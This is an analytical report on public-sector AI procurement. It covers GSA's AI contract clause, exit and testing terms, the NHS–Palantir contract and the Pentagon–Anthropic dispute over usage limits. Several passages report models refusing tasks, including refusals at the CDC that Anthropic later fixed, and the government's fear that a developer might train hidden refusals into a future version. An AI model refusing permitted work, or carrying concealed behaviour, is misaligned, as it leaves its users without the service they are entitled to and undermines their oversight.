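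Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Under GSA's final clause, contractors don't have to pass on the foreign-control rules for open-source components or for fully open models, which publish their weights, code and data. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models.

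Nvidia also argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the comment and traces another change to Jessica Tillipman, an academic at George Washington University. She had suggested a test for records that reveal how the government works, and the final clause contains a similar definition. Not every request was for lighter terms, since hers extended the government's protection.

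The companies also disliked the "unbiased AI principles", which required models to be truthful and free of "ideological dogmas". GSA had been interested in this since at least August 2025, when one of its commissioners said the agency wanted models with "freedom from ideological bias", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. The September text requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective.

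GSA has said it wants to protect public data and speed up AI adoption, and that the final changes reduce duplicated work and make the clause easier for commercial suppliers to follow. Critics thought the drafts would slow adoption. BSA, which represents software companies, warned that the June version would "limit federal access to cutting-edge AI products and services". BSA's members stood to gain from lighter terms, but losing access to products would also have hurt agencies.

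GSA nevertheless kept its ownership of government data, the general ban on training models with that data, and the right to run its own assessments. It even strengthened its right to suspend a model. The clause still prevails over suppliers' commercial terms, and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) predicts that complaints about this will continue. The right to run assessments may have survived partly because automated tests cost most suppliers a similar, fairly small amount, whereas a ban on foreign components would have shut some of them out.

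### The licence for "any lawful" purpose

Some of the March terms would have removed safety limits. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required the supplier to license its system for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the system from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA released the draft soon after Anthropic refused a similar Pentagon demand to allow "all lawful uses".

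Under the March draft, a developer could not have used its own policy forbidding automated scoring of individuals to stop the benefits agency from scoring claimants for fraud risk. The draft would have ruled out a separate filter that enforced the supplier's policy, but it did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a refusal the model had learned in training could apparently stay. Officials who saw only a refusal on the screen would have struggled to tell whether the filter or the training had caused it.

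The same draft required suppliers to report changes that weakened safety guardrails. GSA seems to have wanted protection against models becoming less safe, but also wanted the government, not the supplier, to decide which lawful uses were acceptable. That position is reasonable because legislators and courts answer to the public in a way that a company's policy team does not. But a model may be unable to perform some lawful uses safely. For example, there may be no law against an agency letting a model cut off benefits without a caseworker, even if the developer knows that the model makes too many mistakes.

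The March draft let an agency and a supplier agree in an individual order to alter the licence and the duty to report changes, but not the assessment or suspension rights. A developer could therefore have kept its usage restrictions only by persuading each agency separately to accept them. If it had refused the clause altogether, it would have lost sales to every agency that buys through GSA.

Setting terms before choosing a supplier gives the buyer more leverage to get whatever it wants, including the removal of safeguards. In this case, the suppliers' joint resistance probably helped preserve their safety limits. Trade groups opposed the licence while also raising concerns about intellectual property and liability, so their motives were at least partly commercial. GSA narrowed it in June, and neither FedScoop's description of the final text nor the one in MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract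 Safeguards Take Effect* mentions the broad licence or the ban on refusals.

### What an agency can do under the final text

The government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. An American benefits agency could use this right to check every week whether the model's recommendations had changed, without negotiating a separate right.

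Under the March draft, GSA did not have to show suppliers its tests or methods. Secrecy makes it harder for a supplier to train its model to pass the tests, but it also prevents the supplier from pointing out mistakes in the questions. An agency could reduce this problem by having an outside expert check the test before it uses the results against a supplier.

A poor test result does not by itself put the supplier in breach, because the supplier owes only reasonable efforts on accuracy and objectivity and could show that it made them even if the model failed. An agency would therefore find it difficult to end the contract for cause based on a test alone. Suspension is simpler because the agency can do it at any time without proving fault. Each order should state whether the agency keeps paying during a suspension. Otherwise, the agency may hesitate to suspend.

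The supplier must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or behavioural limits, or makes the model less truthful or capable. In the March draft, the seven days began when the supplier identified the change, so an agency could have used a weakened model for a week or more before hearing about it. An agency that runs its own weekly check might find out sooner.

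If the government ends a contract for cause, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs can't exceed 25 per cent of the affected order. An agency that spent $1.5 million removing a system bought under a $4 million order could recover at most $1 million. On a one-dollar OneGov order, the cap would be 25 cents. The cap therefore protects agencies least when a supplier has charged very little to get its product into use.

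The supplier must provide "commercially reasonable means" for human overseers to intervene in the system and trace what it did. If the system retrieves documents or acts in several steps, it must provide a summary of the recorded steps, but it need not explain the model's internal reasoning. A caseworker might learn that the system opened a medical report before it recommended refusal, but not why the report mattered.

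### What the clause leaves out

The clause does not require a supplier to take a safety test before it wins a contract, and it sets no pass marks. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum tells agencies to test proposed systems as far as practicable, but an agency that wants to exclude bidders for poor results still has to write the test and the pass mark into its own tender.

The right to run assessments doesn't require anyone to run them, and an agency without testers can't run them unless GSA does the work centrally. The March draft gave the government access to the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which amounts to ordinary use with some automation. Testers with that access would learn little about whether the model could help an attacker.

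Nvidia's principle that obligations should follow the data works better for privacy than for safety. A company that never receives government data can't leak it. But suppose an integrator runs a model on its own servers and the developer never sees the agency's files. The developer still knows whether its latest version has weaker safeguards, and the clause may not require it to tell anyone. The integrator must notify the agency, but Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that it may depend on the developer for the information. The agency therefore still needs a signed letter from the developer.

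### Existing contracts and the Schedule

The clause applies to GSA tenders issued on or after 19 October. Officials may also add it to earlier tenders and existing contracts. Under a general GSA rule, adding it to an existing contract requires "appropriate consideration" (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). In contract law, consideration means something of value given in return, so GSA may have to pay for the clause or concede something else. In a new tender, GSA can make accepting the clause a condition of winning.

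Under Schedule contracts, GSA can send all of its suppliers the same change at once, called a mass modification. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026), published in April when lawyers expected the clause that summer, explains that suppliers get 60 days to accept and that GSA can decline to extend the contract of a company that refuses. Exceptions are possible but rare. This gives GSA more bargaining power over existing suppliers than an agency with a single contract has, because a company that refuses could lose its place on the whole Schedule.

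GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule on 6 November, through an update called Refresh 34, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) still described this as a plan on 17 November, so it is unclear whether GSA met that date. An agency that orders from the Schedule should check that the supplier's contract contains the clause and, if it does not, put the terms the agency needs into the order.

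Even if GSA kept to its date, the clause came late for some of the most important suppliers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic joined the Schedule in August 2025, more than 14 months before the clause took effect. Agencies had already placed orders and staff had got used to the products before GSA settled the terms.

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that departs from its published regulations and lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent. Making it permanent requires formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, which would give suppliers another chance to seek changes to the wording. GSA has not announced a date for the rulemaking. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that some of the earlier commenters were relieved by the September text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

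### The Defense Department's guidance on "unbiased" AI

A few weeks after GSA dropped most of its language on unbiased AI, the Defense Department told its buyers to pursue a similar aim. Harper (2026) reported on 23 October, in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, that a memo from the department's contracting policy office supports President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI. Lyskawa (2026) reported in November, in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, that the memo's broad wording could lead officials to apply it unevenly and could deter smaller, nontraditional contractors from bidding.

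The concern is plausible, although the guidance is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on bids. One contracting officer might accept a company's written assurance that its model is neutral, while another demands test results for the same product. A large contractor can prepare for the stricter officer and spread the cost over many bids, but a small one may decide that a single defence contract isn't worth the legal fees. Companies that do bid may charge more to cover the risk that an official later calls their model biased.

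Defence buyers could reduce this risk by defining "neutral" with a published test. For example, they might give each model 200 pairs of requests that differ only in the political party they mention, and limit how often a model answers one request in a pair but refuses the other. The test would cover only part of what people mean by neutrality, but a small company could run it before deciding whether to bid.

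## Keeping leverage after the contract is signed

A supplier that passes a published test before winning the contract may fail it a year later, after its model has changed and its rivals have moved on to other work. The agency's leverage then depends largely on how much it would cost to leave the supplier.

### What a cheaper exit is worth

In the three-bidder example, A, B and C can supply the system for £15 million, £16 million and £17 million, and A has won the contract at £16 million. A testing clause added late would be worth £6 million to the agency and cost any supplier £2 million, leaving a surplus of £4 million. Because switching suppliers would cost £5 million, the agency cannot credibly threaten to leave, so it splits the surplus evenly with A and gains £2 million.

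If the agency held a new competition without A, B would win at 19, so leaving makes sense only if switching costs less than 3. If good exit terms have cut the switching cost to 1, the agency would gain 2 by leaving, and A would lose its profit of 1.

If both sides expect the agency to leave when talks fail, A has more to lose. Agreeing on the clause is worth 5 to the two of them combined, which is the clause's net benefit of 4 plus A's existing profit of 1. If talks fail, the agency gets 2 and A gets nothing. Splitting the difference of 3 equally gives the agency 3.5 in total, with A charging 2.5 for the clause. The exit terms have improved the agency's result by 1.5.

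| Switching cost | Agency's gain if the clause costs every supplier 2 | Agency's gain if the clause costs A 7, and B and C 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 3 |

With a switching cost of zero, the agency does as well as if it had put the clause in the tender. In the right-hand column, A can't provide the clause at a price worth paying, so at a switching cost of 1 the agency moves to B. A could offer to cut its price by up to 1 to keep the contract, but the agency gains more by switching.

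The 1.5 is an upper limit, because in some bargaining theories an outside option matters only if it beats the deal a party would have got anyway. In *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton found that this described their subjects' bargains better than splitting the difference. On that view, the exit terms add nothing to the price the agency negotiates at a switching cost of 1, because leaving is worth 2 and the agency would have got 2 anyway. The gain of 2 in the right-hand column doesn't depend on which theory is right, because there the agency actually leaves. Exit terms are therefore most reliably useful against a supplier that can't meet a new safety requirement.

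The figures also give a rough budget for making exit easier. An agency that thinks it has a 50% chance of needing one such clause could justify spending up to £750,000 if every supplier could provide the clause cheaply, and up to £1 million if supplier A could not.

### Retesting, suspension and payment

A right to test new versions gives the agency leverage only if untested versions stay out of use. A supplier may propose that a new version counts as accepted unless the agency objects within ten days. If the agency's only tester were away, the agency would then accept a version it hadn't tested, so the contract should require the new version to stay switched off until the agency approves it in writing.

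Retesting costs more than it first appears because caseworkers have to decide every file afresh. A test with 1,200 valid claims from each of five groups of claimants requires 6,000 decisions. At 20 minutes a file and £30 an hour, that comes to £60,000, or £360,000 a year if the developer releases six versions. The agency could spend less by running the full test only when the weekly check triggers it, but it would miss some problems that appear only in the larger sample.

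The agency can suspend the system after a failed test only if its staff can do the work without it. Suppose 100 caseworkers used to decide 2,000 claims a week by hand, and 60 now decide the same number with the system. If the agency suspends it, the 60 will get through about 1,200 claims a week and the backlog will grow by 800 a week. A supplier that knows this has little reason to fear suspension. GSA's clause gives American agencies the right to suspend a model at any time, but they have the same problem because they still need enough staff to do the work without it.

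The agency can make suspension less disruptive by arranging to switch off only part of the system, such as the recommendations to refuse, while keeping the file summaries. It could also work without the system for one day every quarter, which would delay about 160 claims each time but keep staff in practice. Payment should stop during a suspension that follows a failed test. Otherwise the supplier can wait until the agency gives in because of the backlog.

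A milder remedy is to hold back part of the fee until the version in use has passed. If A's £16 million covers four years, A earns £1 million a quarter, and the agency might hold back 15 per cent, or £150,000. A fair system fails the earlier example's test about 7 per cent of the time, so A would lose £10,500 a quarter on average, and bidders will add this to their prices. If the agency allows the single retest and combines the results, the expected loss falls to £1,500 a quarter or less.

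Suppose a fault costs £400,000 to fix, and the supplier loses £150,000 for every quarter in which its system fails. The repair pays for itself only if the contract has at least nine months left. In the last six months, the supplier would do better to accept the deductions. To keep the incentive to fix faults, the agency can hold back a larger share of the payment towards the end, or keep some of the money until the supplier has handed everything over to its successor.

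Payment by results can also distort what the supplier works on. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that strong rewards for tasks a buyer can measure draw effort away from tasks it can't. If A's fee depends only on wrong refusals, A may neglect the explanations that caseworkers need to spot a bad recommendation. This is a reason to keep the held-back share of the fee modest and to reserve suspension for serious failures.

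### Prices and dates fixed at the award

An option gives the agency the right to buy something later at a price the supplier quoted during the competition. Options suit things the agency can describe in advance but may not need, such as a separate test environment, deeper evaluation access or six months' help moving to another supplier. In the three-bidder example, an option on the testing clause at £2 million would give the agency its full gain of £4 million whenever it used the option, even if switching suppliers would cost £5 million.

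Bidders will quote high prices for options that don't affect their scores, so the agency should multiply each option's price by the probability of using it and add the result to the bid price it compares. A £2 million option with a one-in-two chance of use would count as £1 million. Options are little use when the agency described the wrong thing or the market price has since fallen. A price for extra computing fixed in 2026 may be far above the market price by 2028.

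A break clause lets the agency leave at a set date without proving fault. It also makes the supplier's income less certain, so the supplier will charge for the risk. Suppose supplier A spends £1.2 million on setting up the system and expects to recover it evenly over four years. If the agency may leave after one year, A might ask for a break fee of £900,000 to cover what it hasn't yet recovered, which adds to the cost of switching. If the agency instead pays for the setup separately at the start, it spends the same amount if it stays, and has no break fee for setup to discourage it from leaving.

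American federal agencies can usually end a contract for their own convenience at any time, after paying for work already done. But neither this right nor a break clause provides a replacement system. If a competition takes 24 weeks and the old and new systems then have to run side by side for three months, the agency has to start the competition about nine months before the break date, often before it has decided whether to leave.

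### The NHS and Palantir

England's National Health Service uses its Federated Data Platform to connect records that hospitals hold in different systems, and staff use it to schedule operations and manage beds. In November 2023, NHS England awarded the work to a group led by Palantir, in a deal worth up to £330 million over seven years. According to its *Contract explainer*, NHS England committed to only the first three years, from March 2024, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice.

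*What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for MPs, explains that the contract's "break clause" is really the option not to extend. MPs and newspapers usually dated it to February 2027, although the first term runs until March. NHS England had to give 90 days' notice, so ministers had to decide by December 2026.

In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged ministers to use the clause and either build a replacement or find a British supplier (*MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). It also wanted a fully costed exit plan by the end of the year (Computer Weekly, *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*). A health committee also asked for preparations to start at once. In October the government replied that it would develop a strategy against supplier lock-in, but it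 neither promised to use the clause nor ruled it out (Science and Technology Committee, *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation*, 2026).

By then it was almost certainly too late for an orderly replacement before March. Ayub Bhayat, the official responsible for the platform, told the health committee in June that the original procurement had taken more than 15 months, according to the UK Parliament transcript. A purchase of that length would have had to begin in December 2025, six months before the first committee reported. Bhayat hoped newer procurement law might allow a quicker process, but couldn't say whether a new supplier would be ready in time.

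At the same hearing, Rob Thompson, the health service's chief technology officer, said switching suppliers takes one to three years. The NHS would have to stop developing the platform while its replacement caught up, so patients would miss improvements. He also thought the current platform worked "incredibly well" and that no one could be sure of the next one. The minister, Preet Kaur Gill, denied that the NHS was locked in and pointed to the contract's exit terms.

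*UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (Novara Media, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a government review later found that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive. Hegarty, who works for Foxglove, a group that campaigns against the deal, called that reasoning "nonsense" in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* (2026). He cites a contract schedule that obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after the contract ends. If he reads it correctly, refusing the extension would not have meant switching the platform off in March. But the support wouldn't have solved Thompson's problem of halted development, and Hegarty doesn't give its price.

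How much the NHS would lose by leaving depends on how much the platform helps. Palantir's Louis Mosley forecast £150 million in benefits by the end of the decade, or £5 for every pound spent, according to The London Economic's *Ministers look to scrap Palantir's £330m NHS contract*. In TechRadar's *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS’s fragmented governance problem?*, a security executive quotes a less favourable official projection that the whole programme will cost £1.1 billion over its lifetime and bring £808 million in benefits. The statistics regulator found in July that NHS England lacked evidence for claims that the platform had directly improved performance. The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* cites a report that 52 of the 139 trusts counted as "live" used none of the platform's applications.

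NHS England had hired Imperial College Health Partners to evaluate the platform, but the final report is not due until 2029. Ministers therefore reached the break date without the evidence that would have helped them most. A buyer should schedule an evaluation to finish before the break date, with enough time left to run a competition.

The two sides also disagree about what the NHS could keep if it left Palantir. NHS England says it owns the shared data model and the products it commissioned, and can export data at any time. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, argues in TechRadar's *Government considers break clause in Palantir’s £330 million NHS data contract* that the contract leaves the NHS with no software and no rights to the supplier's know-how. Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the underlying product. The NHS could probably keep its data and designs but would have to rebuild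 much of the working software on another product.

On 16 November the government announced it would extend Palantir's NHS contract to March 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new procurement will begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. The health minister, James Frith, called the extension "a bridge, not the destination", and did not say whether Palantir could bid again. Palantir welcomed the decision as good for patients. Good Law Project, which had campaigned for an exit, called it a "government climbdown", according to The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*.

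The new timetable leaves little time to spare. A procurement that starts in July 2027 would finish in January 2029, two months before the contract ends. One that starts in December 2027 would finish in June 2029, three months after the contract ends. On Thompson's estimate, the move itself could take much longer, so the NHS will probably need either the support period or another extension. According to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026), the transition work is due to begin in January 2027, which may help.

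The clause gave MPs a date to organise around, and ministers have now promised a competition that they might otherwise have put off until 2031. But it didn't give ministers a practical way to leave the contract in 2027. The argument was about trust, value and dependence on an American company, so the case offers little evidence of how Palantir would have responded to a new safety requirement.

Some departments have left their suppliers. The housing ministry, for example, replaced Palantir's system for the Homes for Ukraine scheme with its own and says this saved millions of pounds, according to *Palantir’s UK Troubles Expose the Limits of 'Free' Tech Deals* (Dark, 2026), an opinion piece by a critic of the company. But that system served only one scheme, and one that serves more than a hundred hospital trusts would probably be harder to replace.

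### Rehearsing the exit

A buyer can find out what it would keep after leaving a supplier by trying a small-scale switch. The benefits agency should first own everything a new supplier would need: the claims data and past decisions, the prompts (the instructions sent to the model with each file), the test files, the logs, and the code that connects the system to the agency's records. If the integrator retrained a model for the agency, the agency may not be able to take the model with it, but it can keep the examples used to retrain it.

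Suppliers may charge more to hand over their prompts, but prompts tuned for one model can work badly with another, so they are often worth less than they seem. The test files are more valuable because the agency can use them to measure how well a new model does the job and rewrite the prompts until the model passes.

Once a year, the agency could give the exported material to another company or its own engineers and ask them to process 500 old files on a different model, which might cost £60,000. The first attempt will probably turn up missing fields, undocumented codes and connections that only one of the supplier's engineers understands. The tender should require the supplier to fix these at its own expense, and the agency should record how many hours the work took, because that gives a much better estimate of the switching cost than anything in a written exit plan.

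Rehearsals fail when the current supplier runs them or when they use only a small set of tidy files. They also need staff. Bhayat told MPs that the NHS bodies using the platform would have fewer digital staff than before. A buyer that has lost its engineers will depend on its supplier's staff, whatever the contract's terms on data.

### Keeping a second supplier at work

The surest way for a government to know that another supplier can do the job is to pay that supplier to do part of it now. This practice is called second sourcing, and most of the economic research on it concerns weapons. *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (James Anton and Dennis Yao, 1987) models a government that buys a new system from its developer. The developer's costs fall as it gains experience, but the government can't observe those costs. After the first production run, a second manufacturer bids against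 the developer for the remaining work.

The prospect of that auction limits what the developer can charge. But the second manufacturer has less experience, so its costs may be higher, and the developer learns nothing from the units its rival makes. The model also includes an older, more expensive system. Under the contracts that minimise the government's costs, the government switches back to the older system if the developer's costs turn out to be high. The threat to switch is credible even though the older system is expensive. For the benefits agency, the fallback is deciding claims by hand, which is another reason to keep caseworkers in practice.

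The agency could send 80 per cent of files to A and 20 per cent to B, and every quarter move 10 per cent of the files to whichever system refuses fewer valid claims, without letting either share fall below 20 per cent. It would have to connect, test and secure two systems, and explain why two people with identical claims might get different recommendations. The guaranteed 20 per cent keeps B available but gives it less reason to improve, and a supplier with so few files may assign its weaker staff to them.

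When only a few developers can meet the need, one real alternative can still preserve most of the agency's threat to leave. In the three-bidder example, suppose C leaves the market and the switching cost is 1, so the agency has to bargain with B alone. If they split the gain equally, B would charge 19.5 and the agency would gain 1.5 by leaving, compared with 2 when C's presence held B's price down. But if B could name its own price, the agency would gain almost nothing.

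Two suppliers that both expect a share of the contract may also keep prices high without speaking to each other. *Coordination in Split Award Auctions* (Anton and Yao, 1992) showed that either supplier can block a split by asking a very high price for its part, which lets their bids settle at a level that suits both.

Second sourcing helps least when the suppliers aren't independent. Two integrators that use the same developer's model give the agency some power over integrators' prices but none over the developer, and a fault in the model will affect both. If every capable developer refuses the same test access, moving the agency's files between them won't help either. The agency could then use a weaker model whose developer accepts the terms. For classified work, a government could pay for a second developer's security checks, but would have to do so long before it needed that developer.

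### When the law allows a new requirement

Even if supplier A agrees to a testing clause after the contract is signed, procurement law may not allow the agency to add it. The law limits changes to signed contracts because otherwise a buyer could hold a competition for one thing and then buy another.

Under Article 72 of the European Union's procurement directive, a "substantial" change to a contract generally requires a new competition. A change is substantial if it would have attracted other bidders or led to a different winner, if it extends the contract considerably, or if it shifts the economic balance towards the supplier in a way the contract didn't provide for. In the version of the example where testing costs A 7, B would have won had the clause been in the tender, so adding it later would probably be unlawful, even if A offered it. Where the clause costs A only 2, the agency has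 a better case for adding it, but paying A 4 for it might still shift the balance in A's favour. The exemption for small changes wouldn't apply, because it is limited to 10 per cent of the price of a service contract, and 4 is 25 per cent of the price of 16.

Britain's Procurement Act has a similar test in section 74. A change is substantial if it alters the contract's length by more than 10 per cent of the maximum term, materially changes the contract's scope, or materially shifts the economic balance towards the supplier. The Act also allows some changes that deal with a risk the buyer named in the tender notice but couldn't address in the contract, provided they raise the contract's value by no more than half. A buyer could name the risk that a future model gains dangerous abilities.

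In the United States, an agency must open any change that goes beyond the scope of the original contract to competition. The leading case is *AT&T Communications v. Wiltel* (1993), in which a rival objected when the government added faster circuits to a telephone contract. The appeals court asked whether bidders should have expected such a change, and found that they should have, partly because the contract provided for improvements as technology advanced. Even a change within scope needs the supplier's written agreement under the standard federal terms for commercial products, which agencies use to buy much of their AI.

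A review clause solves most of these problems if the buyer writes it before the tender. It sets out which changes the buyer may make later, when, and at what price. Since every bidder has seen and priced the clause, a losing company can't easily claim that it would have bid differently. European law requires such clauses to be "clear, precise and unequivocal", and British law requires the possibility to appear in both the tender notice and the contract. A right to make "any changes needed for safety" would probably be too vague. The benefits agency might write:

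> The agency may add or replace tests that relate to a risk named in the specification, up to twice a year and after 30 days' notice. If a changed version of the model can take actions that the tested version could not, the agency may also require the additional evaluation access listed in the annex. The supplier provides both at the prices in its final tender. Changes under this clause may add no more than 15 per cent to the contract price and may not alter the system's purpose.

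The limit on the total may be too low if the developer changes the model more often than the agency expected. The last condition matters most if the agency later wants the system to decide claims instead of recommending decisions. Letting the system decide claims would probably change the nature of the contract in both Britain and the European Union, so no review clause would cover it and the agency would need a new tender.

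## A dispute over terms after award: the Pentagon and Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon tried to widen the permitted uses of Claude, an Anthropic AI model it already relied on, to any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, and by March 2026 the government had shut the company out of military work. In this dispute the supplier wanted the safety limits and the buyer opposed them, whereas the benefits agency wants safety terms that a supplier may resist.

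### Which terms came first

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has since renamed the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review.

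The best public record of the terms is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026, the military policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

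The companies that ran the platforms had agreed to this policy, so the limits reached the Pentagon through integrators. Lin's order doesn't quote the July 2025 agreement, so it doesn't show whether that agreement repeated the limits. But the Pentagon clearly knew that Anthropic's terms applied. In its memo against the company, the Pentagon complained that Anthropic had questioned a use that the terms in Anthropic's contract with a prime contractor allowed.

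The demand for "all lawful uses" came later. Lin dates it to autumn 2025, and The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic dates it to September. The two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services, requiring each to allow "any lawful use".

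GenAI.mil was a new deployment, so the Pentagon could argue that it had raised its term before signing. But its staff already depended on Claude elsewhere, and a refusal by Anthropic put that work at risk too.

### From ultimatum to removal order

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential.

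Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence.

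Hegseth made the formal finding on 3 March. A later order gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The California court dates that order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), relying on the appeals court's opinion, dates it to 6 March. On 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here". Michael had also written the memo that justified the designation.

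### What each side argued

The Pentagon mainly argued that an elected government, not a company, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in an April post that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, and that operational control does not belong to "a tech company" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*).

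The Pentagon also wanted a tool it could depend on during operations, when officers can't wait for a company's approval. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans.

Anthropic said it accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. It also thought that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The company had been open about its limits throughout, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

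Anthropic's case seems stronger on weapons than on surveillance. Whether Claude can safely control a weapon is partly a technical question. As the developer, Anthropic knows a good deal about how Claude fails, though the Pentagon could also run tests. Whether surveillance law is adequate is mainly a question for Congress, but nothing obliges a company to sell a tool for a purpose it thinks the law has failed to regulate.

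The Pentagon's argument about dependability weakened in court. Once Claude Gov is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what users type. The government dropped the claim in Michael's memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and it tests each new version before deciding whether to install it.

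### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One was under section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces, and the other was under section 4713 of the laws on public contracts, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| Question | California district court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
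|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct? | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
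| Did Anthropic have a right to be heard first? | Yes | No, because the matter was urgent |
| Result | The court struck down the designation | The court upheld the designation by 2 to 1 |

Lin held that section 3252 deals with covert acts such as planting malicious code, not with a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth hadn't properly considered milder measures, and that the wrong official had assessed the risk. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

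In the appeals court, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that "manipulate" in section 4713 covers what a supplier does to its product, whatever its reasons, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of slowly reviewing each system.

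The evidence for that fear looks weak. The known refusals included some at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The two bans on military use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them in Claude Gov. However, the majority was considering how the company might change later versions, and a developer that can train a model to refuse one task can presumably train it to refuse another. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, but that description applies equally to the models of Anthropic's rivals.

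The courts disagreed most sharply about the Pentagon's motive, which both inferred from timing. Lin noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's restrictions for two years and acted only after the company criticised it publicly, and concluded that the criticism was the cause. The appeals court noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and acted only after the company refused the contract term, and concluded that the refusal was the cause. Timing can't show which court was right, because Anthropic's statement of 26 February was both its refusal and its criticism.

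Officials' written statements at the time support Lin's view. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael complained in his memo about its conduct in the press. Perhaps both courts were partly right. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon dropped it, but officials' anger better explains why the government tried to stop every agency and military contractor from dealing with the company.

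Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling, arguing that "manipulate", read alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously", covers only hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's terms or risk being labelled a threat to national security. National Law Review suggests that the label could now apply to a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay.

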